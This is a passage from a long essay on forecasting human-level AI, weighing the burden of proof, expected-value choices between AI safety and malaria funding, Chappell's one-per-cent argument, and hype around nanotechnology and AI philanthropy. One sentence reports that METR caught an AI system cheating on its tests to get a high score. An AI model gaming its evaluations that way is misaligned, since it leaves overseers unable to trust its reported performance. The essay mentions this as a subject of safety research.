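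| First-year chance of 1 in 1,000 | 48% | 4 times |
| Even odds after 3,000 years | 24% | 13 times |
| One chance in 1,000 each century | 1% | About 400 times |

Almost any encouraging news would be enough to support the prediction from the first starting point, while even today's AI systems might not be enough from the last. Two people can therefore agree about what those systems show and still disagree about whether the prediction is well supported or absurd. Asking for a reasoned probability is sensible, but much of the argument then becomes about which comparison to use, and an advocate can pick whichever one suits him. Karnofsky discloses that Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run, produced most of the reports he relies on.

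Karnofsky also objects that most of the sceptical comparisons are too general. Someone who rejects every claim that a cause is hugely important would do so even in the most important century. That is true, but it doesn't make the rule a bad one. Predicting that a start-up won't become the next Google would have been correct for nearly every start-up except Google itself. Whether to keep such a rule depends on how much harm its rare mistakes do.

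The rule has less force against a prediction for the year 3000, because that prediction doesn't make the present century special. Similarly, the past two hundred years of steady economic growth are a better argument against a transformation by 2036 than against one in a later century.

### Declining to give a number

When Yudkowsky and Aaronson talked in 2009, Aaronson wanted to use Bayesian reasoning only where he knew what the possibilities were. You can list the six outcomes of rolling a die, but nobody can list all the ways people might succeed or fail at building AI over the next thousand years, and probabilities spread over an incomplete list may mean very little. A reader with the username Shmi made a similar point under Aaronson's 2023 post, calling the uncertainty about AI "Knightian", after the economist Frank Knight, which means that nobody can usefully put odds on it.

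A forecaster can give a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Suppose she thinks any probability from 5% to 95% is defensible for human-level AI by 3000. If she then sees evidence that is eight times as likely if such AI will arrive by then as if it won't, the bottom of her range rises to about 30% and the top to about 99%. The evidence narrows her range without requiring her to choose a figure within it.

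Someone who suspends judgment completely about whether such AI will exist by 3000 can't learn from any evidence short of the machine itself. If she counts every probability between 0 and 1 as defensible, then however strong the evidence is, some of those probabilities are low enough to remain close to zero after she updates on it, so she ends with the same range she started with.

An appeal to ignorance is also hard to confine to one subject. Sceptical theists argue that people know too little about God's reasons to say that any evil is pointless, and critics reply that this would undermine many of our other beliefs. *Why AI doomsayers are like sceptical theists and why it matters* argues that Bostrom's defence of the credibility of AI risk makes a similar appeal and could do similar damage. Sceptics about AI face the same difficulty. Someone who won't put odds on human-level AI because nobody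 understands it should be just as unwilling to say that it won't arrive in her lifetime.

A numerical prediction may have little thought behind it. When asked for the chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, Aaronson said 2%. He joked that this was the geometric mean of the 50% his rationalist friends would find sane and the 0.1% his other friends would, so both groups would sneer at him equally.

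### Was Aaronson careless or unlucky?

Aaronson wrote his 2023 post after people on Twitter mocked him for saying "a few thousand years". He agreed that he should have taken seriously the prospect that AI might start to transform civilisation within the next decade. He had thought he was being radically uncertain, but he decided that he had "placed the burden of proof only on those saying a dramatic change would happen". He thought most of the world had made the same mistake about COVID in early 2020.

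Aaronson also defended himself. Yudkowsky had expected somebody to discover a revolutionary key to AI, but instead companies made neural networks bigger. Neither man foresaw this, and hardly any AI experts did. Kurzweil did, but he attached such precise dates to his predictions that Aaronson couldn't believe he had a sound method. Even with hindsight, Aaronson knew of no principle that would have led him to the right answer. When he saw the evidence, during the pandemic, he changed his mind and took a position at OpenAI to work on AI safety.

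In the comments, the machine learning researcher Misha Belkin told a similar story. He said that in 2010 people in his field thought they understood the theory of learning fairly well, and the theory suggested that such progress should be impossible with any foreseeable method. A reader called Steve E said that in the 2009 disagreement Aaronson was "wrong for the right reasons" and Yudkowsky "right for the wrong reasons".

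This is a good defence against the charge that Aaronson should have predicted language models, but a weaker defence of "a few thousand years". If he could not tell from any trend when human-level AI would come, he also had no grounds for ruling out the next twenty years, and should have given that period a reasonable probability. Somebody who had given rapid progress a 10% chance could call the outcome bad luck, but Aaronson gave no such figure, and his ranges started at hundreds of years.

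One of his own examples also counts against the bad-luck explanation. In 2014, he thought that a chatbot trained on all the text on the internet should be far better than existing ones. He wondered why nobody was trying it and assumed the experts had a good reason. So he had useful evidence but let his respect for the experts outweigh it.

His mistake therefore seems to come mostly from the standard he used and only partly from bad luck. But we can't conclude from two memorable surprises, AI and COVID, that the opposite default would be better, because we rarely remember the dramatic predictions that didn't come true. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rule of always predicting no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to how many questions were about rare events and slow trends.

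Who bears the burden of proof depends on the length of the forecast. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance of something that overturns how people live. The chance of no such change is then 98% for next year, about 55% for the next thirty years, and about three in a billion for the 974 years to 3000. A sceptic who expects next year to resemble this one can reasonably leave the burden of proof with her opponents, but this stops being reasonable as the forecast gets longer. Aaronson makes a similar point when he observes that decades bring change even though most weeks don't seem to.

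Something will almost certainly transform the world by 3000, but people who predict human-level AI have to give reasons for expecting that particular transformation. A sceptic who puts the chance of human-level AI by then at 2% has to give reasons too.

### Making a forecast for 3000 testable today

A forecast needs precise terms before anyone can test it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines will reach "parity" with human intelligence before 2040, which forecasters give a 96% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the figure but think it means little for policy, because the question defines parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They say that if the forecast were about parity in the ordinary sense, managing the move to AGI safely should be a global priority.

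One question in the 2022 tournament avoided arguments over definitions by asking whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. That question will be easy to settle in 2030, but a forecast for 3000 can't rely on the judgment of someone alive today. It needs a test that people with no connection to the forecasters could run, such as a broad set of cognitive tasks on which the machine must do at least as well as people, with rules for replacing outdated tasks.

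The forecaster also has to state a probability and say in advance what would change it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments choose concrete events that would make them reconsider their assumptions, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself or automating more than half of AI research.

Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI an 80% chance by 3000, and gives the software milestone a 60% chance by 2030. If she says that reaching it would raise her forecast for 3000 to 84%, then missing it has to lower the forecast to 74%, because the two possibilities must average out to what she believes now:

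0.6 × 84% + 0.4 × 74% = 80%

If a forecaster says that success in AI research would raise her forecast but failure wouldn't lower it, she has contradicted herself, and anyone can point this out today without waiting until 3000. Likewise, a sceptic who starts at 10% can't treat every failure as confirmation and every success as irrelevant.

Since a single milestone changes a forecast for 3000 so little, the forecaster should also describe what would change her forecast a lot. She might say she would lower her probability to 40% if companies kept spending at today's level for fifty years but their best systems stopped improving. She might lower it only to 75% if companies stopped spending before progress stalled, because that would mostly show that people had stopped trying. Sarma and colleagues similarly want forecasts that depend on conditions such as investment, so that decision-makers can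 see what their own choices might change.

The tournament's next group of questions closes in 2030. A forecaster who has written down beforehand how each result would change her probability for 3000 can then show whether she changed it by as much as she said she would. Good scores on the 2030 questions won't prove that anyone is right about 3000.

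## When a distant prospect should change what researchers do now

Maya and Tom, two imaginary funders, both give human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving by 3000. Maya gives it a 50% chance of arriving in the next 30 years, and Tom gives it 2%. Both are considering a grant for research on keeping such AI safe.

Suppose they agree that the research would be worth 100 units of benefit if human-level AI arrived within 30 years. If it arrived later, the research would be worth only 1 unit, because by then other people would have done the same work or the machines would be quite different. The expected value is each benefit multiplied by its probability:

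Maya: 0.50 × 100 + 0.40 × 1 = 50.4

Tom: 0.02 × 100 + 0.88 × 1 ≈ 2.9

If the same money would buy 10 units of benefit from malaria research, Maya should fund the safety research and Tom should fund the malaria research, even though they agree about the year 3000 and neither has made a mistake.

If Tom raised his forecast for 3000 to 99% but kept his 2% for the next 30 years, the value of the research would rise by less than a tenth of a unit. If he instead moved eight percentage points from the later centuries to the next 30 years, the research would be worth 10.8 units and he should fund it.

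The late arrival of AI matters more if research done now will still be useful then. The table shows what the research is worth to each of them, depending on how much of its value it keeps.

| Value if AI arrives after 30 years | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2 |
| 1 | 50.4 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 54 | 10.8 |
| 50 | 70 | 46 |
| 100 | 90 | 90 |

Tom should switch to safety research once it would be worth more than about 9 units if AI arrives late. If it would be worth 100 units, the arrival date makes no difference, and the forecast for 3000 is the only probability either of them needs.

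Few projects would be worth even 9 units out of 100. Suppose the research keeps its full value for 30 years and then loses half of it every *h* years, and Tom spreads his 88% evenly over the remaining centuries. For the research to be worth 9 units on average, *h* must be about 60, which means it must still have half its value after 90 years. Unlike most papers from 1936, Alan Turing's paper on what machines can compute would meet that standard.

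Work can also keep its value because nobody will be able to do it later. A linguist who records the last speakers of a language this year doesn't need to know whether anyone will use the recordings in 2050 or 2500.

### Aaronson's reasons for doing something else

Aaronson's position in 2008 was close to Tom's, since he guessed that human-level AI would take many centuries or millennia. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he gave five reasons for not spending his life worrying about it.

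He thought the most important reason not to spend his life on AI was that there were vastly easier questions nobody could answer yet. He compared AI to P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his own field, which he didn't spend his life on either. P versus NP is roughly the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Researchers who face a question like this learn to look for an easier one that somebody would probably have to answer first.

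That is good advice for someone trying to build human-level AI, but less good for someone preparing for it. P versus NP has no deadline. If a company builds human-level AI in 2040, a researcher who planned to study its safety after settling the easier questions will have run out of time.

Aaronson also thought that the further away a goal is, the more likely we are to discover that it was the wrong goal. He couldn't say what discovery might make uploading a brain to a computer look silly, but he gave that little weight because the goal was so distant. He asked whether anyone before 1950 had written a prediction about the 21st century that didn't now seem mostly quaint. Michael Vassar replied in the comments that this nearly contradicted Aaronson's own guess. If distant goals tend to turn out to be wrong, it is odd to expect people to work steadily towards human-level AI for a thousand years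 and then achieve it.

His third reason was that a few specialists were enough. He thought there was little worth saying about the singularity and that other people were already saying it well. He had no objection to a few people devoting their lives to it, just as a few should worry about asteroids, but this left everyone else with less need to think about it.

This reason applies to Maya as well as Tom. Suppose the total benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Adding one researcher to a field of a thousand then produces about a hundredth as much benefit as adding one to a field of ten. If Maya based her figure of 100 units on a field of ten people and later learns that it has a thousand, the grant's value falls from 50.4 units to about 0.5. She should then fund malaria research, even though she still expects human-level AI soon.

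The other two reasons were about optimism. One was the Doomsday Argument, according to which, if civilisations usually grow exponentially until they destroy themselves, most people who ever live will live shortly before the end, so we shouldn't assume that our history has just begun. The other was his experience of AI research. At twelve, he tried to write a program that could pass for a person in conversation, and he got stuck on the part that was supposed to understand the question. He concluded that a field can make exciting progress without being on course to reach its ultimate goal in our lifetimes.

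The economist Robin Hanson accepted much of this in his reply, *Aaronson on Singularity*. He agreed that hand-coded AI was far off and that people might prefer to spread the Enlightenment before facing new technology. But he pointed out that people can't choose the order in which things happen, and said they should try not to be caught unprepared. He expected brain emulation within about half a century and wanted people who think about future policy on poverty, ecology and population to take it into account. Much of his disagreement with Aaronson therefore came from the date he expected.

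Aaronson conceded in 2009 that an early date would change his conclusion. A reader had complained that debating the singularity was pointless because it would either arrive or not, and nobody could plan for it. Aaronson replied that if someone believed both that it was near and that our actions had "even a fighting chance" of affecting it in predictable ways, it would make sense for them to be "really, really obsessed" with it, as Yudkowsky was.

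He was right to include the second condition. Maya's estimate of 100 units assumes that the research helps, but companies might also learn from it how to build dangerous machines sooner. If the research has a 55% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 45% chance of doing 100 units of harm, it is worth 10 units on average if AI arrives soon. Maya thinks there is a 50% chance of that, so the grant is worth about 5 units to her, half as much as malaria research.

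### When "if" becomes "then"

People often start with a distant possibility and end up treating it as an urgent problem without giving a reason for the change. The philosopher and historian of science Nordmann (2007) calls this "foreshortening the conditional" in *If and Then*, a paper about nanotechnology and plans to enhance human beings.

His clearest example concerns immortality. It is reasonable to say that if we could ever stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But in the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that researchers can achieve immortality in a relevant period is already complicit in murder. The treatment is only a possibility in the first half of the argument, but it has become inevitable by the second.

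Trend lines can have the same effect. In 2002, paralysed patients could use a brain–computer interface to spell words at 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 they could do so at 40 bits a minute. Draft minutes from a workshop suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, patients might communicate about as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that faster spelling by concentration is not a step towards a machine that transmits thoughts.

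He thinks the practical harm is that people waste scarce ethical concern on futures that may never come. While ethicists were debating machines controlled by thought, doctors were already treating patients with electrodes that changed their movements and moods at the flick of a switch. He contrasts this with global warming, where people first made sure that the trend was real and then asked how to slow it, without needing to assume a scientific breakthrough or work out an ethics for life under water.

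Nordmann applies the criticism to human-level AI, quoting an essay in which Nick Bostrom writes that assuming AI is impossible, or thousands of years away, seems at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Bostrom concludes that it is important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann objects that this treats a lack of certainty as if it made both outcomes equally likely, and he compares it to creationists demanding equal treatment because biologists can't give absolute proofs. The comparison is harsh, since Bostrom asked people only to consider the possibility. Still, the fact that nobody has shown something to be impossible isn't a reason to study it, because that is true of far too many things.

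The mistake is slightly different with a forecast for 3000. Someone who gives human-level AI a 90% chance by then can fairly treat it as very likely. But if she concludes that we must therefore prepare now, she is assuming it will arrive soon, which her 90% doesn't support.

But human-level AI is a better subject for ethics now than it was in 2007, by one of Nordmann's own standards. He says we can recognise a reasonable extrapolation by whether it underwrites currently funded research. OpenAI's charter commits the company to building AGI, so the goal now shapes researchers' daily work. Nordmann would still want critics to examine the promise and the research rather than the imagined results. *From Nano to Quantum* describes a similar proposal by Nordmann and Arie Rip, a scholar of science and technology, for a "reality check" on a technology's promises before any ethical debate.

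In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that if ethicists refused to consider speculative scenarios, science would have no ethical guidance and some of the most important projects in ethics would be impossible. In her view, it doesn't matter much whether an issue is current, or even likely, because people should concentrate on whatever does the most good. A bad enough outcome can be worth preparing for even if it will probably never happen.

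Roache is right that being speculative doesn't disqualify a subject, but Nordmann is right that attention is scarce, so her calculation should subtract the present benefit given up by studying it. Her method then gives Nordmann's answer with Tom's numbers, since 10 units of present benefit are worth more than 2.9 speculative ones, and the opposite answer with Maya's.

Grunwald, who writes on the philosophy of technology, takes a position between them. He accepts speculation about future technologies as exploratory philosophy, provided people are clear about how little they know, but denies that it can count as applied ethics.

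In *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, Eline de Jong (2025) argues that the right kind of ethical analysis depends on how mature the technology is. Ethicists who start too early have to guess at the consequences, but if they wait too long, the technology may be too entrenched to change. She recommends starting, when uncertainty is greatest, by asking who is promoting a vision of the technology, what they assume, and who would have to live with the results. Detailed study of consequences becomes more useful as the technology develops.

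This seems sensible for quantum computers, her main example. For AI, it depends on the later stages lasting long enough to study. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues thought it unlikely but possible that superhuman AI would follow human-level AI within two years. If it did, there would be very little time to begin a detailed study of the consequences.

### Chappell's argument from a one per cent chance

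Many people who support AI safety research don't claim that human-level AI is probably near. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, tries to assume as little as possible. He is a philosopher, and he addresses people who think the subject isn't worth discussing at all. In outline, the argument runs:

1. It is only a matter of time before people develop superhuman AI.
2. We can't be confident that it is more than a decade away, and should give it at least a 1% chance within five years.
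3. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it.
4. We shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or of humanity losing control, and a 1% chance within a decade of a technology that we might not survive is such a risk.

He concludes that the risk calls for urgent investigation and precautions. His first premise is roughly a confident forecast for the year 3000, but the argument would work just as well without it. Someone who thought superhuman AI had a 1% chance of arriving by 2031 and no chance afterwards would have to accept the same conclusion. But someone certain that it would arrive in 2800 could reject the argument by denying the second premise.

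An AI researcher replied under the post that the chance in any particular decade was far below 1%. He argued that language models were not a route to superhuman AI because they couldn't recognise which abilities they lacked and then learn them efficiently. He also thought early progress was a poor guide. Ada Lovelace and her contemporaries were excited about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer in the 1840s, but the first general-purpose electronic computer wasn't finished until 1945.

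Chappell answered that superhuman AI is unusually likely to arrive in a decade when progress has surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts think it could come soon. He thought it less likely to arrive centuries after the first impressive progress. If it didn't arrive within a century, he would suspect that nobody could build it. Someone who shares this view should put much of her probability on the coming decades and relatively little on the years between 2126 and 3000, so her forecasts for arrival by 2126 and by 3000 should be nearly the same.

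It would have been reasonable in 1843 to give rapid progress a 1% chance, even though the progress didn't come, so Lovelace's example doesn't refute him. The researcher would need strong evidence to put the chance well below 1%, and his confidence that language models lack something essential doesn't seem to be enough. Even careful forecasters such as Cotra have recently underestimated these systems.

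His other objections were about whether research would help. He said that companies, universities and governments already took AI risk seriously, so it wasn't neglected. He argued that nobody could study the safety of a technology that didn't exist, so most safety research dealt with side issues. He added that these objections would stand even if he accepted the 1%. Chappell replied that he didn't know enough about safety research to comment.

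That leaves a gap in the argument as a guide to funding, because research that has no effect on the danger is worth nothing, however likely the danger is. But the claim that nobody can study the problem yet is too strong. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests, so at least one existing system has pursued a high score in a way its testers didn't want. Researchers can study why this happens and try to prevent it. Nobody knows how much of what they learn will apply to human-level AI, and the answer probably depends on whether such AI descends from today's models. Research on today's models is therefore worth most if human-level AI arrives soon, so the difference between Maya and Tom matters here too.

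A reader who forecasts for a living took a more moderate position. He thought society should probably spend something on the risk of AGI in the next ten years, but he gave his own money to animal welfare. These views are consistent because a problem can deserve some of society's resources without being the best use of an extra pound.

### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

A 1% chance within a decade is low, but people insure themselves against much less likely events. *A small chance of disaster* gives the example of a fire extinguisher, which may be worth buying even though your house probably won't catch fire, because a fire would be so bad. If the chance of a fire is 1 in 1,000 each year, a fire would do £200,000 of damage, and an extinguisher would halve that, the extinguisher saves £100 a year on average. The same paper criticises climate scientists for concentrating on the most likely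 outcomes, when an unlikely one may matter more.

Median dates for AI can mislead people in the same way. Tom's median is centuries away, yet 2 of his 2.9 units come from the 2% chance that human-level AI arrives within 30 years.

This reasoning is much harder to accept when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes are astronomical. Wilkinson's *The unexpected value of the future* compares a certain benefit to people alive now or soon with a small chance of improving lives in the far future. If everyone's life counts equally, benefits add up and we choose by expected value, the gamble is better as long as it could improve enough lives. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of helping 10¹⁵ people helps a million people on average, so it is better than helping a thousand people for certain.

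Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's Mugging. A stranger says he will use magic to help a trillion people if you hand over your wallet. If you think the chance that he is telling the truth is too small, he can promise to help a trillion trillion. Unless the probability you assign to his promises falls as fast as they grow, he will eventually name a number so large that the expected benefit outweighs the loss of your wallet.

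Chappell is inclined to treat an astronomical promise like the stranger's as less credible in proportion to its size. He doesn't do the same for the risk of human extinction, because he finds those stakes much more believable. This is a judgment about particular claims, so a critic who finds the claims about AI nearly as far-fetched as the stranger's could use the same method to dismiss them.

In an earlier post, *X-Risk Agnosticism*, he suggests that society should devote some resources to investigating and reducing the risk of global catastrophe unless we are extremely confident there won't be one, perhaps with the chance below one in a million. One reader of his 2026 argument put the risk of human extinction in the next ten years at one in ten million and concluded that more investigation wasn't urgent. The two could accept the same threshold and disagree only about the probability. But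 hardly anyone has evidence good enough to distinguish one in ten million from one in ten thousand.

Another response is to reject expected value. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction* defends a rule that gives worse outcomes extra weight. Suppose that, if humanity survives, there is a 60% chance of a future worth 100 units, a 10% chance of a future full of suffering worth −100, and a 30% chance of a future worth nothing. The average is 50. If we give the bad outcome seven times as much weight, the total is −10, which is worse than extinction, valued at zero. Many readers would take this as proof that the argument has gone wrong somewhere, perhaps in assuming that only the total amount of good and bad matters. The paper leaves open which assumption to give up.

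Maya and Tom both think human-level AI will very probably arrive, so a 90% forecast for 3000 is still not a case of Pascal's Mugging. Their difficulty is mostly that they disagree about when, which a funder can handle in ordinary ways, such as waiting for more information or choosing work that will stay useful.

A tiny probability can return, however, if someone tries to justify present work by its effect on the distant future. Suppose a paper written this year has a one-in-a-trillion chance of making things go better when human-level AI arrives in 2700, and that 10¹⁵ lives are at stake. With a 90% chance of arrival, the paper's expected value is

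0.9 × 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁵ = 900 lives

The 90% is the best-supported number in that calculation, but the answer depends almost entirely on the made-up figure of one in a trillion. If that figure should have been one in a quadrillion, the paper is worth less than one life, and if the paper is as likely to do harm as good, it is worth nothing. An advocate therefore can't answer the objection about tiny probabilities just by pointing out that AI will probably arrive by 3000.

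### Work that is useful at any date

Suppose a project would be worth 15 units if human-level AI arrived at any time before 3000. At a 90% probability of arrival, Maya and Tom would both value it at 0.9 × 15, or 13.5 units. Tom should prefer it to malaria research. Maya would prefer the specialised safety research, which she values at 50.4 units, but the project would be a reasonable compromise if they shared a budget and had to agree. The forecast for 3000 does affect this decision, because at 60% the project would be worth only 9 units to either of them, and both would rate malaria research higher.

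Measurement is a good candidate for work to do now, especially when nobody can repeat it later. METR timed people on only a few of its longest tasks. Researchers could time many more professionals on long tasks while people who work without AI are still easy to find. In twenty years, there may be few of them left. AI systems will probably outgrow the benchmarks quickly, but records of what people did and how long it took should be useful for longer.

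Basic theory can last too, and it fits Aaronson's advice to start with easier questions that somebody would have to answer anyway. A proof about what any learning method can achieve will still hold in 2400, whereas a technique for correcting one company's language model may be obsolete in three years. But theory can also have the misconceived goals Aaronson warns about. A theorem can be true and still describe nothing that anybody builds, as critics say of the proof by van Rooij and colleagues that learning human-like behaviour is intractable. Funders should probably support several small theoretical projects before committing to a large one.

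A cheap study can also be valuable because it changes what a funder does next. Suppose a third funder, Priya, thinks there is a 20% chance that Maya's forecast is the right one and an 80% chance that Tom's is. For her, the safety research is worth

0.2 × 50.4 + 0.8 × 2.9 ≈ 12.4 units

so she should fund it instead of malaria research. If a study could first tell her for certain whose forecast was right, she would fund safety research in the first case and malaria research in the second:

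0.2 × 50.4 + 0.8 × 10 ≈ 18.1 units

The study would therefore be worth up to 5.7 units to her, more than half as much as the whole malaria grant. No real study is that conclusive, so she should pay less. A study that raised her forecast for 3000 from 90% to 95% but left her forecast for the next 30 years unchanged would be worth nothing to her here, because she would make the same grant either way.

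Hanson thought more study could substantially reduce our ignorance about such questions, and that academics mostly avoided them because they sounded silly. The questions sound less silly now, and some of the useful studies are fairly simple. Naam claims that AI is improving much more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, but his evidence covers only five months at one company. If several companies recorded for another two years how often AI finished real tasks without help, Priya would learn a good deal about whether to believe him. She should ask for the results within those two years, because if the study took twenty-five, she might learn that Maya was right with only five of the thirty years left.

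## How speculative scenarios have moved money and attention

Funders hear many predictions from people who want their money, and a prediction can attract money long before anyone knows whether it is true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, observe that expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody can show that it is useful but somebody has to keep paying for it. Human-level AI has been at that stage since 1956.

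### From promise to requirement

The sociology of expectations is the study of how predictions about a technology affect the people who make them, hear them and pay for them. Van Lente (1993) argued in *Promising technology* that promises turn into requirements, and traced this through a research project at Akzo, the rise of membrane technology, and the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. By 2006 the field was established enough for Borup, Brown and colleagues to write a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*.

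Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe the process as a cycle. It begins with a vague picture of a possible world. People who like the picture work out which specific functions the technology would need. A funder then pays for a project to achieve those functions, which gives the researchers a protected space to work in. Their results lead to new promises and more exact requirements. The gap between the promise and the technology may shrink each time, but it doesn't always.

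Suppose a chemist promises that filters will one day turn seawater into cheap drinking water. A water company asks how cheap, and she says 50 cents a cubic metre. That figure goes into her next contract. She may have picked it without much thought, but now she and anyone else who wants the company's funding have to meet it.

Expectations may collapse suddenly if results fall too far short of them. Borup and Konrad compare this to a bubble bursting, and add that expectations can grow again, sometimes almost unchanged. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) found that patterns of hype varied a lot between internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors. It also found that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels affected one another. For example, investors who lose faith in one company's gene therapy may still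 believe in gene therapy as a whole.

Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips, but the industry adopted it as a plan. Every company knew that if it fell behind the curve, it would fall behind its competitors. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", and they think AGI forecasts work in a similar way. Optimistic forecasts attract funding and talented people, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment and slow it down.

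If investors put money into AI because forecasters expect human-level AI soon, and forecasters then cite that investment as evidence for their forecast, they are counting the same opinion twice. The investment is still relevant because it pays for chips and researchers, but it isn't independent evidence that human-level AI is coming soon.

Competition for grants can also produce overoptimism without any dishonesty. Suppose a technology will really take 30 years, and ten teams make honest estimates that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 15 and 45 years. If a funder chooses the team with the shortest estimate, that estimate will on average be

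15 + 30/11 ≈ 18 years

The funder should therefore expect to wait about twelve years longer than the winning team said, even though none of the ten teams exaggerated. With a hundred teams, the extra wait would be almost fifteen years.

A prediction for the year 3000 is almost useless for raising money in this way, because nobody can put it in a contract. Someone who expects human-level AI within a thousand years and needs a grant this year has a strong incentive to talk about the next ten years instead. The forecasts funders hear are therefore probably earlier, on average, than those people would make with nothing to gain, though this is no reason to dismiss every early forecast.

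### Molecular nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, the engineering of things a few billionths of a metre across, shows what can happen when a grand prediction attracts money. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the prediction that molecular machines called "assemblers" would build almost anything by putting reactive molecules in exactly the right place. They would make goods very cheaply and repair the body from inside. He also warned that machines able to copy themselves might spread out of control, a danger that became known as "grey goo".

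Drexler's book made nanotechnology famous. In 1992, he explained his ideas to a US Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore, who became vice president the following year. The chemist Richard Smalley, who later shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, credited the book with starting his interest in nanotechnology. He became one of the field's most effective advocates in Washington.

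President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. He spoke of storing the contents of the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube and of detecting tumours when they were only a few cells across. He said some of these goals might take twenty years or more, and gave that as a reason for the government to fund the research. The programme's budget was just under half a billion dollars in its first year and more than a billion by 2005.

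It is hard to say how much of this money Drexler's vision brought in. Chip makers wanted smaller transistors anyway, and chemists had been making molecules for over a century. Borup and Konrad describe nanotechnology as an umbrella term that gathered work from existing fields such as materials physics, chemistry and biochemistry. A chemist could keep doing much the same research and apply for money under a more exciting name. But scientists also found that the name limited what they could do, and some criticised it.

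In *Beyond Truth*, Hessenbruch (2005) explains why a scientist might accept that drawback. Funders had become less interested in filling gaps in knowledge than in useful results, but the value of research might become visible only after twenty years of commercial development. A chemist who had to justify a grant in 2005 by its benefits in 2025 could offer little more than a prediction, and some scientists responded by hyping their work.

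Drexler's vision then became a problem for the people it had helped, because the public might turn against the whole field if it associated nanotechnology with grey goo. In 2001, Smalley argued that assemblers were impossible. He said a machine would need to hold many atoms at once to control a chemical reaction, and there wasn't room for that many "fingers". The atoms would also stick to the fingers, so the machine couldn't release them.

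The two men argued about this in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, already build proteins according to instructions. Smalley answered that the machinery of cells works in water and can't make things like steel or silicon chips. Drexler said his machines would work without water and bring reactive molecules together mechanically. Smalley wasn't persuaded and accused Drexler of frightening children with stories about self-replicating robots.

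Drexler's ribosome example plays the same part as the brain does in arguments for human-level AI. It shows that some molecular machines are possible, but not that engineers can build one that works in different conditions and with different materials. Smalley had a good point about water, but he was too quick to conclude from the faults of one design that every design was impossible. Neither man had a working device that could settle the matter.

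Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, to study whether molecular self-assembly could be used for manufacturing. In its 2006 report, the council's committee accepted that people could make theoretical calculations about such systems, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient they would eventually be, or which research would lead to them. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental results connected to the theory.

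That seems a sensible answer for a funder. The committee asked Drexler's supporters for an experiment they could do within a few years, without having to decide whether he was right in principle. Under a similar rule for AI, a funder would support someone who can demonstrate a problem in a current system and explain how it bears on later ones, but not someone who can only say that human-level AI is likely by 3000.

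The programme paid for new materials, smaller electronics, better instruments, medical research and some work on whether tiny particles are toxic, but almost nothing went to Drexler's assemblers. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars formed in 2002, names nanotechnologies among the fields that rely heavily on visionary claims, and says that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to what follows. In this case, the hype and the research were also partly about different things. Stain-resistant fabric, for example, is a product of nanotechnology, but it isn't evidence for or against a machine that builds furniture out of molecules.

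We should therefore be careful about calling a speculative prediction successful because its field prospered. Drexler's prediction may have attracted money, and that money clearly produced useful science, but his main claim is about as untested as it was in 1986. The failure to build assemblers is also weak evidence that they are impossible, because hardly anyone received money to try.

### Giving to AI safety

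In AI, the same prediction has attracted money from both people excited by it and people frightened by it. Thorstad recalls that Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to bring about the singularity sooner, and wrote in 2001 that reaching it as fast as possible was the "Interim Meaning of Life". He expected it to solve many of the world's worst problems. The institute, now MIRI, later became known for warning that superhuman AI might kill everyone.

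Frightening predictions can attract a lot of attention. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asks why pessimistic stories about AI have done so well in the media, and argues that the popularity of such visions is closely connected with how people direct research and fund innovation. People are also much slower to become disappointed with a warning than with an ordinary promise. Investors notice when a company promises a cure and doesn't deliver it, but when a safety researcher promises to help prevent a catastrophe and none occurs, she may have succeeded or there may never have been a danger.

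Large donors began to take up the subject soon after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. In 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, for research on keeping AI beneficial. In 2017, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) awarded $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and Karnofsky joined its board. The second grant gave Open Philanthropy influence over an organisation that was trying to build AGI, so it could have sped up the technology as well as made it safer.

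Thorstad, who rejects the singularity hypothesis, claims that it significantly affected philanthropy through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. In his account, the hypothesis helped shift donations from causes such as global health towards longtermist causes, which are chosen mainly for their effect on the far future. He cites several books and papers on longtermism and the risks of AI but does not say how much money moved.

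Without sums, the claim could mean three things. Global health might have received less money than before, a smaller share of the total, or less than it would have if nobody had worried about AI. The following example uses an imaginary foundation, with all figures in millions of dollars.

| | Global health | AI safety | Global health's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| After | 200 | 50 | 80% |

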